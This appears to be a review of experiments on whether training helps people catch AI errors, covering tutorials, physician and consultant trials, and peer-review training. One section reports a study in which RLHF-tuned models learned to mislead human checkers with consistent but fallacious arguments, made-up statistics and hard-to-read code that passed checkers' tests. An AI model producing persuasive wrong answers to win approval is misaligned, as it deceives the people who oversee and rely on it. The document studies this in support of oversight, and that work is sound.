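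For a fairer comparison, researchers would randomly assign pupils to the workshop, the text or no lesson, and give them all the same prewritten answers, some with known errors, as well as a live chatbot. They could then report how often each group accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, and whether talking to the chatbot changed either rate.

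## Tutorials on where a particular model goes wrong

A tutorial on a particular model, unlike a general lesson about AI, can teach people which kinds of answers to doubt. A checker who knows that the model usually gets dates right but often gets percentages wrong can accept the dates and rework the percentages.

People are slow to learn on their own where a particular model goes wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and only partly learn its strengths and weaknesses. Someone who has seen a chatbot write a good poem will probably expect it to add numbers correctly too.

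### Choosing examples that correct a wrong picture

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) starts from a model of how people decide when to trust an AI. In this model, a person facing a new question recalls similar questions on which the AI did well or badly and takes a vote among them, giving closer matches more weight. A person who recalls none falls back on habit, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure. Each remembered example has a radius, which is how different a new question can be before the person stops applying what the example taught them.

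Whether someone should use the AI on a question depends on the person as well as the AI, because using it makes sense only where it is less likely to be wrong than the person. The researchers then had a computer pick the teaching examples one at a time, each time adding the example and radius that would prevent the most further errors. If every lesson holds throughout its radius, this procedure prevents at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many errors as the best possible list of the same length.

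The method works much better when the designer knows the learner's habits and error rates. In simulations with 30 examples, learners ended up 6.4 percentage points short of the ideal when the researchers knew both, compared with 15.1 points when the researchers knew neither and the learners also generalised imprecisely. Learners with no teaching were 16.7 points short.

Human trainees went through four steps for each example:

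1. They answered the question or pressed a button to let the AI answer it.
2. They saw the right answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have used the AI.
3. They saw two similar questions, one on each side of the point where the lesson stopped holding, and the words most typical of that group of questions.
4. They wrote a rule in their own words, which they could look up during the test.

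The researchers tested this on 150 crowd workers, 50 in each of three groups, with questions about passages from Wikipedia. They had first examined a leading model but found only a few small groups of errors, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on the others.

After nine teaching examples, 25 of the 50 trainees had written down the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Trainees averaged 58.2 and untrained workers 57.6, on a scale where 100 means every answer matched the correct one word for word. The comparison put trainees at an unfair disadvantage, because only the untrained workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

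Trainees who wrote down the right lessons scored 62.8, and the other trainees scored 53.5. The lessons may not explain the gap, since careful people probably write better notes and also answer more questions correctly. Even trainees who wrote down the right lessons often ignored them. The answers they took from the AI scored only 53.4, although the AI was always right on the topics it was good at.

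### Finding the weak spots and describing them

Half of these trainees could not write a good rule, so the next version supplied the rules. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, collected data on how well people did without the AI and on when they chose to use it. Their program, IntegrAI, mapped the items into a mathematical space where similar items lie close together. It then searched for regions where people would make fewer errors if they changed their habit, by using the AI more or ignoring it. Each region had a minimum and maximum size, and most of its items had to call for the same decision.

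A language model then described each region in a sentence, based on 15 items from inside it and five from outside. The program looked for items that contradicted the description, added them to the lists and had the model write a new description. For a set of pictures of empty highways at night, the first description did not mention that the roads were empty. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the descriptions mentioned the lack of traffic.

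In the tutorial, people answered one item from each region and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the description of the region, the accuracy of people and of the AI within it, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tried the tutorial on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and saw GPT-3.5's answer and one-sentence explanation.

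| Accuracy | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no tutorial | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after tutorial | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the traffic-light task, the tutorial raised accuracy by 5.4 points (p = 0.042, corrected for multiple comparisons), and trained people did better than the AI alone or people alone. On the MMLU questions, the tutorial had no additional effect. People without the tutorial had also read a card giving the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on some groups of items, so the comparison measures only what the tutorial added to the card.

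Even in the traffic-light task, people may not have learned the model's weak spots. Another group only practiced with feedback on examples chosen by a different program, and saw no descriptions of regions. They scored 80.4%, not significantly better than people who had no tutorial, but the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of training could also easily be chance. Practice with feedback may therefore explain much of the gain, as it did for the Czech readers in Milička and colleagues' experiment.

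The descriptions are another reason for doubt. One describes a region of city streets and highways in typical traffic without severe weather, and another describes city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs. It is hard to see how anyone could use these to decide when to trust the model.

The published accuracy figures also combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. Trained people used the AI's answer on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% without the tutorial, so part of the accuracy gain may have come from accepting more right answers rather than catching more wrong ones.

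### Why the exam questions were harder to teach

The most obvious difference is that people and the AI were equally good at spotting traffic lights, while GPT-3.5 was 20 points better than people at the exam questions. Knowing that the model is weak in a subject helps only someone who does better than the model there. If the model gets 60% right in its worst subject and the checker would get 50%, the checker should still accept its answers. A professional could look the answer up or ask a colleague, so this may matter less at work than in the experiment.

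Mozannar and colleagues add that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes gave it away. Some said that the question did not contain enough information to answer it, so even untrained people knew when to look harder. (Live confidence signals work in a similar way, but at the moment of judgement.)

The regions may also have been too coarse. Most of the descriptions only named a subject, such as marketing, sociology or mathematics. A checker who knows that a model often fails at mathematics can put more effort there, which can raise sensitivity across a mixed set of questions. Within mathematics, though, the checker has equal reason to doubt every answer, as the Estonian students did with their puzzles.

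Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the MMLU tutorial failed. They first found that GPT-3.5 did have weak spots worth teaching. They then tested whether programs could find and describe known weak spots. Another language model rated each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

IntegrAI scored between 2.4 and 3.3 on average, depending on the model and subject. According to the researchers, a description rated 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead. IntegrAI's description for abstract algebra, for example, referred to complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning. A simpler method gave a language model all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common. It often scored higher, but its scores ranged from 2.2 to 4.5.

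Finally, Stringham and colleagues questioned how Mozannar and colleagues had measured success. Someone may realise that a model will probably fail and still not know the answer, and if success is measured by accuracy on the task, this looks like a failure of teaching. Stringham's group therefore asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, only whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied the original MMLU descriptions and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large (p = 0.0009, Cohen's d = 0.88).

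Most of this gain may have come from learning how the test worked. Five of the questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response to them was that no lesson applied. Nobody gave that response before the tutorial, when there were no lessons to apply, and 63% did afterwards. If those five questions made up a quarter of the test, they alone added about 16 points to the average score. The whole gain was about 11 points for people with graduate training in computer science and 20 points for the others. The result is also weaker because the study had no untrained group.

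People became much better at predicting how GPT-3.5 would do on two subjects the descriptions covered, global facts (from 13% to 87%) and elementary mathematics (from 60% to 92%). But they became much worse on moral scenarios (from 64% to 12%), which the descriptions did not cover. The tutorial had taught them that the model was good at sociology, and they probably took moral questions to be sociology, so they trusted the model where it was weak.

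### Correcting people's view of themselves

Since the best decision depends on both the model's ability and the checker's, a tutorial could also teach people how good they are themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people, using logic questions that ask which statement best fits an argument. People answered each question alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. Everyone answered six questions, then four more, then a final six. For half of them, the middle four were a tutorial that showed the right answer each time and explained their mistake if they had been wrong. The other half answered the same four without feedback. The AI was right on four of the six questions in both the first and last sets.

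The tutorial had no significant overall effect on accuracy or reliance, but it seemed to help people judge their own performance more accurately. Among trainees who had misjudged their score on the first six questions, the average error in estimating their score fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1.

The researchers then looked separately at trainees who had overrated and underrated themselves.

| | Overrated themselves (50 people) | Underrated themselves (37 people) |
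|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Took right advice after a wrong first answer | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

Overraters improved on all three measures, though none of the gains met the study's strict standard of significance. Underraters got worse on all three. He and colleagues suggest that underraters learned they were better than they had thought and began to feel superior to the AI, or that they lost faith in it after seeing its mistakes. The AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, more often than in the tests, so the tutorial did make it look worse than it was. But trainees' ratings of their trust in the AI hardly changed. If the underraters had become overconfident, they should have held on to their own right answers more firmly, but they gave them up more often.

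Luck is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Someone who happens to do well on six questions is more likely to count as an underrater, and would tend to do worse on the next six even without a tutorial. The reverse holds for overraters. Both groups did move towards the overall average of 57%. The same before-and-after figures for participants who had no tutorial would show how much of the change was luck, but the researchers do not report them.

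### Recognisable failures and a model that stays the same

A tutorial of this kind can work only if a model's errors cluster in ways that people can recognise. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) had more success than the MMLU study. Its 225 participants, spread over three kinds of task, read how the AI performed on particular groups of items, which helped them correct its failures and rely on it where it was better. But according to Mozannar and colleagues, the AI and its weaknesses were simulated, so the researchers could make the failures as clearly grouped as they liked.

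People can work around a model's failures when those failures are predictable. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which the AI stopped attacking under a specific condition, such as when an enemy was in one corner of the map and the number of soldiers was odd. Players who understood the condition could lure the enemy out of that corner and keep using the AI. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may be a better partner than a more capable but less predictable one.

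Tutorials seem to have less to teach about the errors of better language models. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills on which a model got at least one problem in three wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later and stronger model, had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A checker who doubted all of GPT-4o's answers to problems requiring that skill, and no others, would miss almost nine in ten of its errors, and up to two thirds of the doubted answers would be right. (The researchers left out another skill, on which accuracy was zero, so the true shares may differ.) A lower cut-off for the error rate would cover more of the errors, but checkers would have more skills to remember and would raise more false alarms.

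The model must also stay the same long enough for people to learn where it fails. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers sort objects with an AI that was right 80% of the time and always failed on one kind of object, such as blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for doing the task themselves, so they made money only if they learned where the AI failed. They learned this more easily when the failures depended on few features and did not occur at random.

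After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the AI with one that was right 85% of the time. If the new AI failed on only some of the old cases, such as small blue squares, workers earned more than they would have without the update. If it made new kinds of error, they earned less, even though the new AI was more accurate, because their knowledge of the old weak spots was now misleading.

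Such changes are common when developers retrain a model on more data. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. The second version was more accurate overall, but it was right on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first had got right. These figures do not carry over to language models, which are very different programs. But chatbot companies also replace their models often, and each new version could make a tutorial out of date. Finding the weak spots again would take a large set of questions with known answers, and the MMLU results suggest that someone would also have to check the descriptions by hand.

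No published study seems to have tested such tutorials on models from 2025 or 2026. The newest experiment, by Stringham and colleagues, appeared in December 2025 and still taught people the weaknesses of GPT-3.5.

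## Trained professionals facing plausible but wrong AI reasoning

Most participants in these tutorial experiments were crowd workers or students. Many could not have answered the questions themselves, so even when they rightly doubted the AI, they had to guess. A doctor checking a diagnosis can work through the case without the AI, which should make its errors easier to find. A few experiments have tested such professionals, but nearly all trained either every participant or none, so they show how professionals handle wrong advice but seldom what effect training had.

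### Forty-four physicians and three faulty cases

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. According to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the trial required at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice in prompting and in judging a model's answers.

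Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the normal reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose 22 doctors to receive the recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, they planted errors in the recommendations for three cases and presented the cases in random order. According to another copy of the record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically important, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

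For each case, participants named three possible diagnoses and gave findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. A plausible diagnosis or a correct finding earned 1 point, and a next step earned 1 point or half a point. The choice of most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer and 9 if it was merely reasonable.

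This case is invented because the researchers have not released theirs. A 61-year-old man with high blood pressure has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is much lower in his left arm than in his right, his ECG is normal, and a blood marker of heart damage is slightly raised. The best diagnosis is a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. The altered recommendation lists a heart attack first, citing the pain, the history of high blood pressure and the raised marker but omitting the difference in blood pressure between his arms. The table is based on one answer for each diagnosis in the "for" and "against" columns, an assumption that gives 30 points in all.

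| Part of the answer | Maximum | Doctor who notices the arms | Doctor who follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Findings for each | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Findings against each | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Most likely diagnosis | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Next steps | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 28.5 (95%) | 18 (60%) |

If the markers did not consider a heart attack even a reasonable answer, the second doctor would get 30%. Because the error is an omission, the doctor can find it only by going back to the case and checking which findings the recommendation doesn't explain.

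In the real trial, doctors who received unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received some faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). The group that received some faulty advice chose the best diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages probably understate the harm from planted errors, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group found the best diagnosis in only about 62% of cases with a planted error. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. On these figures, roughly two in five of the doctors who looked at a faulty recommendation lost a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right. This is a rough estimate,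 and doctors who spotted one error may also have been warier, or had less time, on the remaining cases.

The size of the headline gap depends heavily on the scoring. When the researchers first registered the trial, the most likely diagnosis was worth 2 points out of about 23, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). It was later worth 18 points out of 30, and it accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap. Scores on the rest of the answer seem to have fallen only from about 76% to 69%, and under the original weights the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would have been nearer 8. The researchers last updated the medical registry record six days after the trial ended, so the current version leaves unclear whether they changed the weights before or after they had the answers. The heavier weight is defensible, since a wrong diagnosis matters more than a missing supporting finding,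 and the drop in best diagnoses is large under any weighting.

### What the trial leaves open

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the problem, but not how much the training helped. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. To measure the effect of training, the researchers would have needed to withhold the course from a random half of the doctors before giving them either kind of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, has the same gap because all 72 physicians it recruited had had AI training.

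The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so nobody knows whether doctors with partly faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. An earlier trial from Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included such a group. Of its 58 trained doctors, those who could consult a language model averaged 71.4%, and those limited to conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The cases and scoring may have differed between the two trials, so the gap between this 42.6% and the later trial's 73.3% is not safe evidence that even faulty advice helps.

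Training may also not explain all of the Pakistani doctors' 29-point gain, even though American doctors without a course gained almost nothing. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six cases based on real patients. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, so the doctors evidently left much of its good advice unused. But the Pakistani doctors without AI scored only about 43%, so they had far more to gain than the Americans.

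If the courses had an effect, they may have made doctors more willing to use the model. That would raise scores when the advice was right and lower them when it was wrong, without changing how well doctors could tell the two apart. Neither Pakistani trial can confirm this, but an experiment with management consultants suggests a similar effect.

### A prompting lesson for consultants

The closest thing to a randomised test of training among professionals is an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues first reported in 2023. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) describes how the researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a brief overview of how to write prompts.

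Some consultants did a product-development task that suited GPT-4 well, while others did a task that the researchers expected to be beyond it. The second group had to write a memo of 500 to 750 words to the chief executive of a company with three brands, according to MIT Sloan. They had to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes to get the right answer. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a decisive point in the interviews.

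| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand task: share who got the right answer | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Product task: performance compared with no AI | – | 38% higher | 42.5% higher |

Consultants who had the overview did slightly better where the model was good and worse on the brand task, where it was wrong. One would expect this if the overview led them to rely on the model more. The 10.6-point gap on the brand task is only suggestive, because it would be a little under two standard errors if the six groups were of equal size. It is much more certain that access to GPT-4 itself reduced performance on that task.

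The experiment measured whether the consultants' own answers were right and did not have them assess the model's work. The lesson taught them prompting, not how to check the model's answers. But many professional courses on AI teach much the same thing, and the 20-hour course for doctors covered prompting as well as evaluation.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some graders of AI-written proofs, code, legal analysis or scientific answers to receive training and then reported how many errors the trained and untrained graders caught. Trials with journal reviewers have randomised training and counted how many planted errors the reviewers caught, but people wrote the papers they reviewed.

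### A lecture and one case for medical students

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave a shorter preparation to 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. The students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do. They then worked through a case in a web application, where they ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

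Accuracy rose on average, mostly among students who had done badly before they used the chatbot. This is partly inevitable, since students who already had the right ranking could not improve. Scores rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Of the students whose scores changed, more than a quarter did worse, even though they had recently attended a lecture on AI's limitations.

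Students whose scores rose and students whose scores fell both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose scores stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. If the students whose scores fell had known that the advice was bad, they would presumably have rejected it.

Every student attended the lecture, so, as in the physician trial, there was no untrained group for comparison. The researchers also did not plant errors, so some of the 26 may have misread good advice or talked themselves out of a correct first answer. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers debrief students after the case, which would give them feedback that a lecture alone does not. Researchers could easily test this by debriefing half of a class before giving everyone a second case.

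### What subject knowledge protects against

Knowledge of the subject may help even if AI training adds little. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. After a short training module with guidelines and explained examples, both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, meaning for a specific effort and not with a bare "good job". Two senior tutors had labelled the examples, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

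Participants then judged 20 responses in each of five formats. One format had no AI. The other four showed GPT-4's verdict alone, with a written explanation, with highlighted words, or with both. The researchers arranged for the verdict to be right on 16 of the 20 responses and wrong on four. They put no errors in the first five so that people would not lose confidence early. The table averages the four formats with AI, and the d′ values are estimates from those averages.

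| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Right advice rejected | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| d′ | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes than lay people did, about 30% compared with 20%, but they also rejected more of its correct verdicts. Their d′ was almost identical to that of lay people, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They were just more willing to disagree, which lowered their accuracy because the AI was right 80% of the time. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict.

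So the study is weak evidence about expertise. The tutors did no better than the lay people at the task even without AI, perhaps because the module had taught the lay people what they needed, or because the tutors, whose average age was 22, had little expertise. The study shows that a professional background can make people more willing to overrule a machine without improving their judgement about when to do so.

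When GPT-4 explained its verdict in writing, both groups accepted more wrong advice (p = 0.004) and rejected less right advice (p = 0.004). Accuracy did not change significantly, although people spent several seconds longer on each response. An explanation that is equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong makes people more likely to accept the advice, but no better at judging whether it is right.

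The four responses on which the AI was wrong were also hard for people. Without AI, both groups misjudged slightly more than half of them. The checkers were therefore least able to help on the items where their help mattered.

Physicians did better in a larger experiment with an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, summarises the study, which Orson Xu led and *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The study's nearly 800 participants ranged from lay people to primary care physicians. With explanations, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was wrong and the rationale convincing. Medical students deferred to wrong advice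 more than physicians did.

Xu interprets this as experts testing the explanation against what they already know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence. Unlike the tutors, the physicians had presumably seen many real cases and received some feedback on them. But even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, and they deferred most when the suggestion came with an explanation.

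Radiologists were much more vulnerable in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced.

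With right suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so experience mattered mainly for resisting bad advice. As with the tutors, that resistance could reflect better judgement or just a greater willingness to overrule the machine, though the groups rejected nearly the same share of right suggestions. The study used images, not text, and each suggestion was a category with no argument attached. Dratsch's group, like Chen and colleagues, began with a run of correct advice, which a reliable model also gives its users in ordinary work.

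### Models tuned to win approval

In all of these experiments, the errors either came from an ordinary model or were planted by researchers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of finishing a model's training, makes its errors harder to catch. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and the model is then trained to produce answers that this program rates highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the model can raise its score by getting better at sounding right.

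The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The researchers tuned small models with about 7 billion parameters, using a model based on Meta's Llama 2 for the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs.

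The researchers tuned the reading model in two ways. One used scores from a model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used scores from a model trained on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a scoring model. Checkers in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two easiest tests.

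Then 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, checked the reading answers, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering checked the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Checkers earned more money for correct judgements. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after tuning.

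The tuned models were hardly more accurate, but checkers approved of their answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. The table shows how many wrong answers the checkers caught, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning.

| Task and source of reward | Caught before tuning | Caught after tuning | All judgements wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
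| Reading, general user preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Checkers of the first tuned reading model did worse than chance. The catch rates also overstate how many errors checkers caught, because the researchers counted undecided checkers as having rejected the answer. Reduced effort does not explain the drop, since checkers of the reading answers used their full three minutes both before and after tuning, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the tuned model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

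When the researchers tuned models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled checkers far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

Tuning removed many of the signs that checkers look for, which matters for training checkers. Before tuning, a model defending a wrong answer might begin by arguing for one option and finish by arguing for the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and their causal fallacies were subtler. Both versions invented evidence, but the tuned version's was more convincing. In one case, the tuned model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and a checker cited them as the reason for agreeing.

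Programmers' shortcuts for finding errors also became less useful. Checkers often began by scanning for code that would fail on unusual inputs, but the tuned model made fewer of these obvious mistakes. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so checkers relied on three to five tests of their own. The wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the checker accepted the tuned model's program, which passed 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, but rejected the untuned model's, which passed 58.3%.

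A course that taught people to look for contradictions, irrelevant evidence and common bugs would have worked better on the untuned models. Expert 3 in Russell and colleagues' study was caught out by a newer model that happened to write differently. The tuned models pose a harder problem because their reward favours errors that checkers don't notice, so they can learn to get around any habit the checkers share.

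It is unclear how well the result applies to professionals today. The models were small, and the time limits were short. Reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, too long to read carefully in three minutes. Warm-up examples taught checkers to use the interface, but the researchers neither trained them to find errors nor compared checkers with different levels of expertise. There seems to be no direct follow-up with a leading model and trained checkers.

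In a later study, management consultants used a language model to recommend business decisions and then tried to validate its recommendations. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the model responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes with large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that this compromises any arrangement that depends on a human checker.

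Downes, a Canadian writer on education, objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that its business problem may not have had a correct answer, in which case the model was not necessarily misleading anyone by defending its recommendation. The objection is fair, and the study is better evidence of how a model argues than of how many errors consultants missed. The study is still relevant to the advice to ask a chatbot follow-up questions, which worked well for the French pupils. A follow-up question may produce either a correction or a better argument for the same mistake, and someone who consults only the model has no independent way to tell which.

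## Training peer reviewers to find planted errors

Medical journals have long relied on peer reviewers, usually researchers in a related field, to find mistakes in plausible technical prose before publication. People wrote the manuscripts in the experiments below, so the results bear on AI output only indirectly. But unlike the physician trial in Pakistan, these experiments include a group of experts randomly assigned to receive no training.

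### The BMJ trial

In the main experiment, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 609 reviewers for the BMJ, a British general medical journal, to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*).

The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. They removed the authors' names and changed the titles. The reports covered topics relevant to all areas of health care, such as medical records, so reviewers did not need a particular specialty. Each reviewer assessed one paper before the training.

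The full-day workshop covered what BMJ editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial, and participants took home written instructions and a CD-ROM. The self-taught group received a package based on the same materials by post. Reviewers got another paper two to three months after the training and the last one about six months after that, although in the study's summary the last test is six months after the training. They knew that all three papers were part of a study.

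Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, and the three groups did about equally well. The table shows the results after training.

| | No training | Self-taught package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, 2 to 3 months after training | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Major errors found, last paper | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Recommended rejection, 2 to 3 months after training | 76% | 92% | 84% |

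Two to three months after training, reviewers caught 24% of major errors without training, 35% with the package and 33% after the workshop. Reviewers given the package found on average one more error than untrained reviewers (plausible range 0.65 to 1.37), so the gain is very unlikely to be chance. But trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors. Reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), so they were not short of time.

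About four in five trainees expected their reviews to improve, but editors rated the reviews only slightly higher. On a scale from 1 to 5, the package raised the average rating by 0.29 and the workshop by 0.16. The researchers had decided in advance that a gain of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor.

Dropout may have made the package look more effective than it was. Only 120 of the roughly 200 people assigned to it returned the review two to three months after training, and Schroter and colleagues suspect that many of the others never used the package. If so, the reviewers who remained would be the more diligent ones, which could explain why a package of exercises did as well as a day with editors. Dropout is less likely to explain the whole gain, because the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of errors each reviewer had found before training.

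### Finding more errors or rejecting more papers

All three papers were poor enough to deserve rejection, so the trial gives no false alarm rate or d′. Trained reviewers may have recommended rejection more often because their judgement improved, or because they became more willing to reject any paper.

The number of planted errors reviewers find is better evidence of skill than their rejections, because they get credit only for describing a specific planted error, not for vague doubt about the paper. But a reviewer who lists more complaints will find more planted errors, and the published results don't include a count of unfounded complaints.

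The last paper gives some reason to suspect that part of the change came from reviewers becoming stricter. The package group's lead in errors found shrank from 1.00 to 0.66, but its lead in rejections did not shrink. On that paper, 91% of the group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of untrained reviewers. The training's effect on strictness may have lasted longer than its effect on finding errors.

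### How long the gain lasted

Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent at the last test, but their figures suggest a milder conclusion. Trained reviewers found slightly more errors on the last paper than they had soon after training. The gap narrowed because untrained reviewers improved more, from 2.13 errors to 2.71. They may have learned from reviewing the earlier papers, or the errors in the last paper may have been easier to find. Weaker reviewers were also more likely to leave the study. Those who stopped after the first paper had found 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

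The remaining lead was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, made a simpler comparison in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023). Among 418 reviewers, those with training found an average of 3.25 errors and those without found 2.7. These figures match the BMJ trial's last paper when both kinds of training are combined. The difference of 0.55 has a plausible range of 0.20 to 0.90, which excludes zero.

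Most likely, a small gain lasted at least six months, with trained reviewers finding about half an error more out of nine, or 6 percentage points. That is roughly half the gain measured soon after training. It is still unusually good evidence of lasting benefit, because most experiments on checking AI output end on the day of the training.

### The errors that reviewers caught and missed

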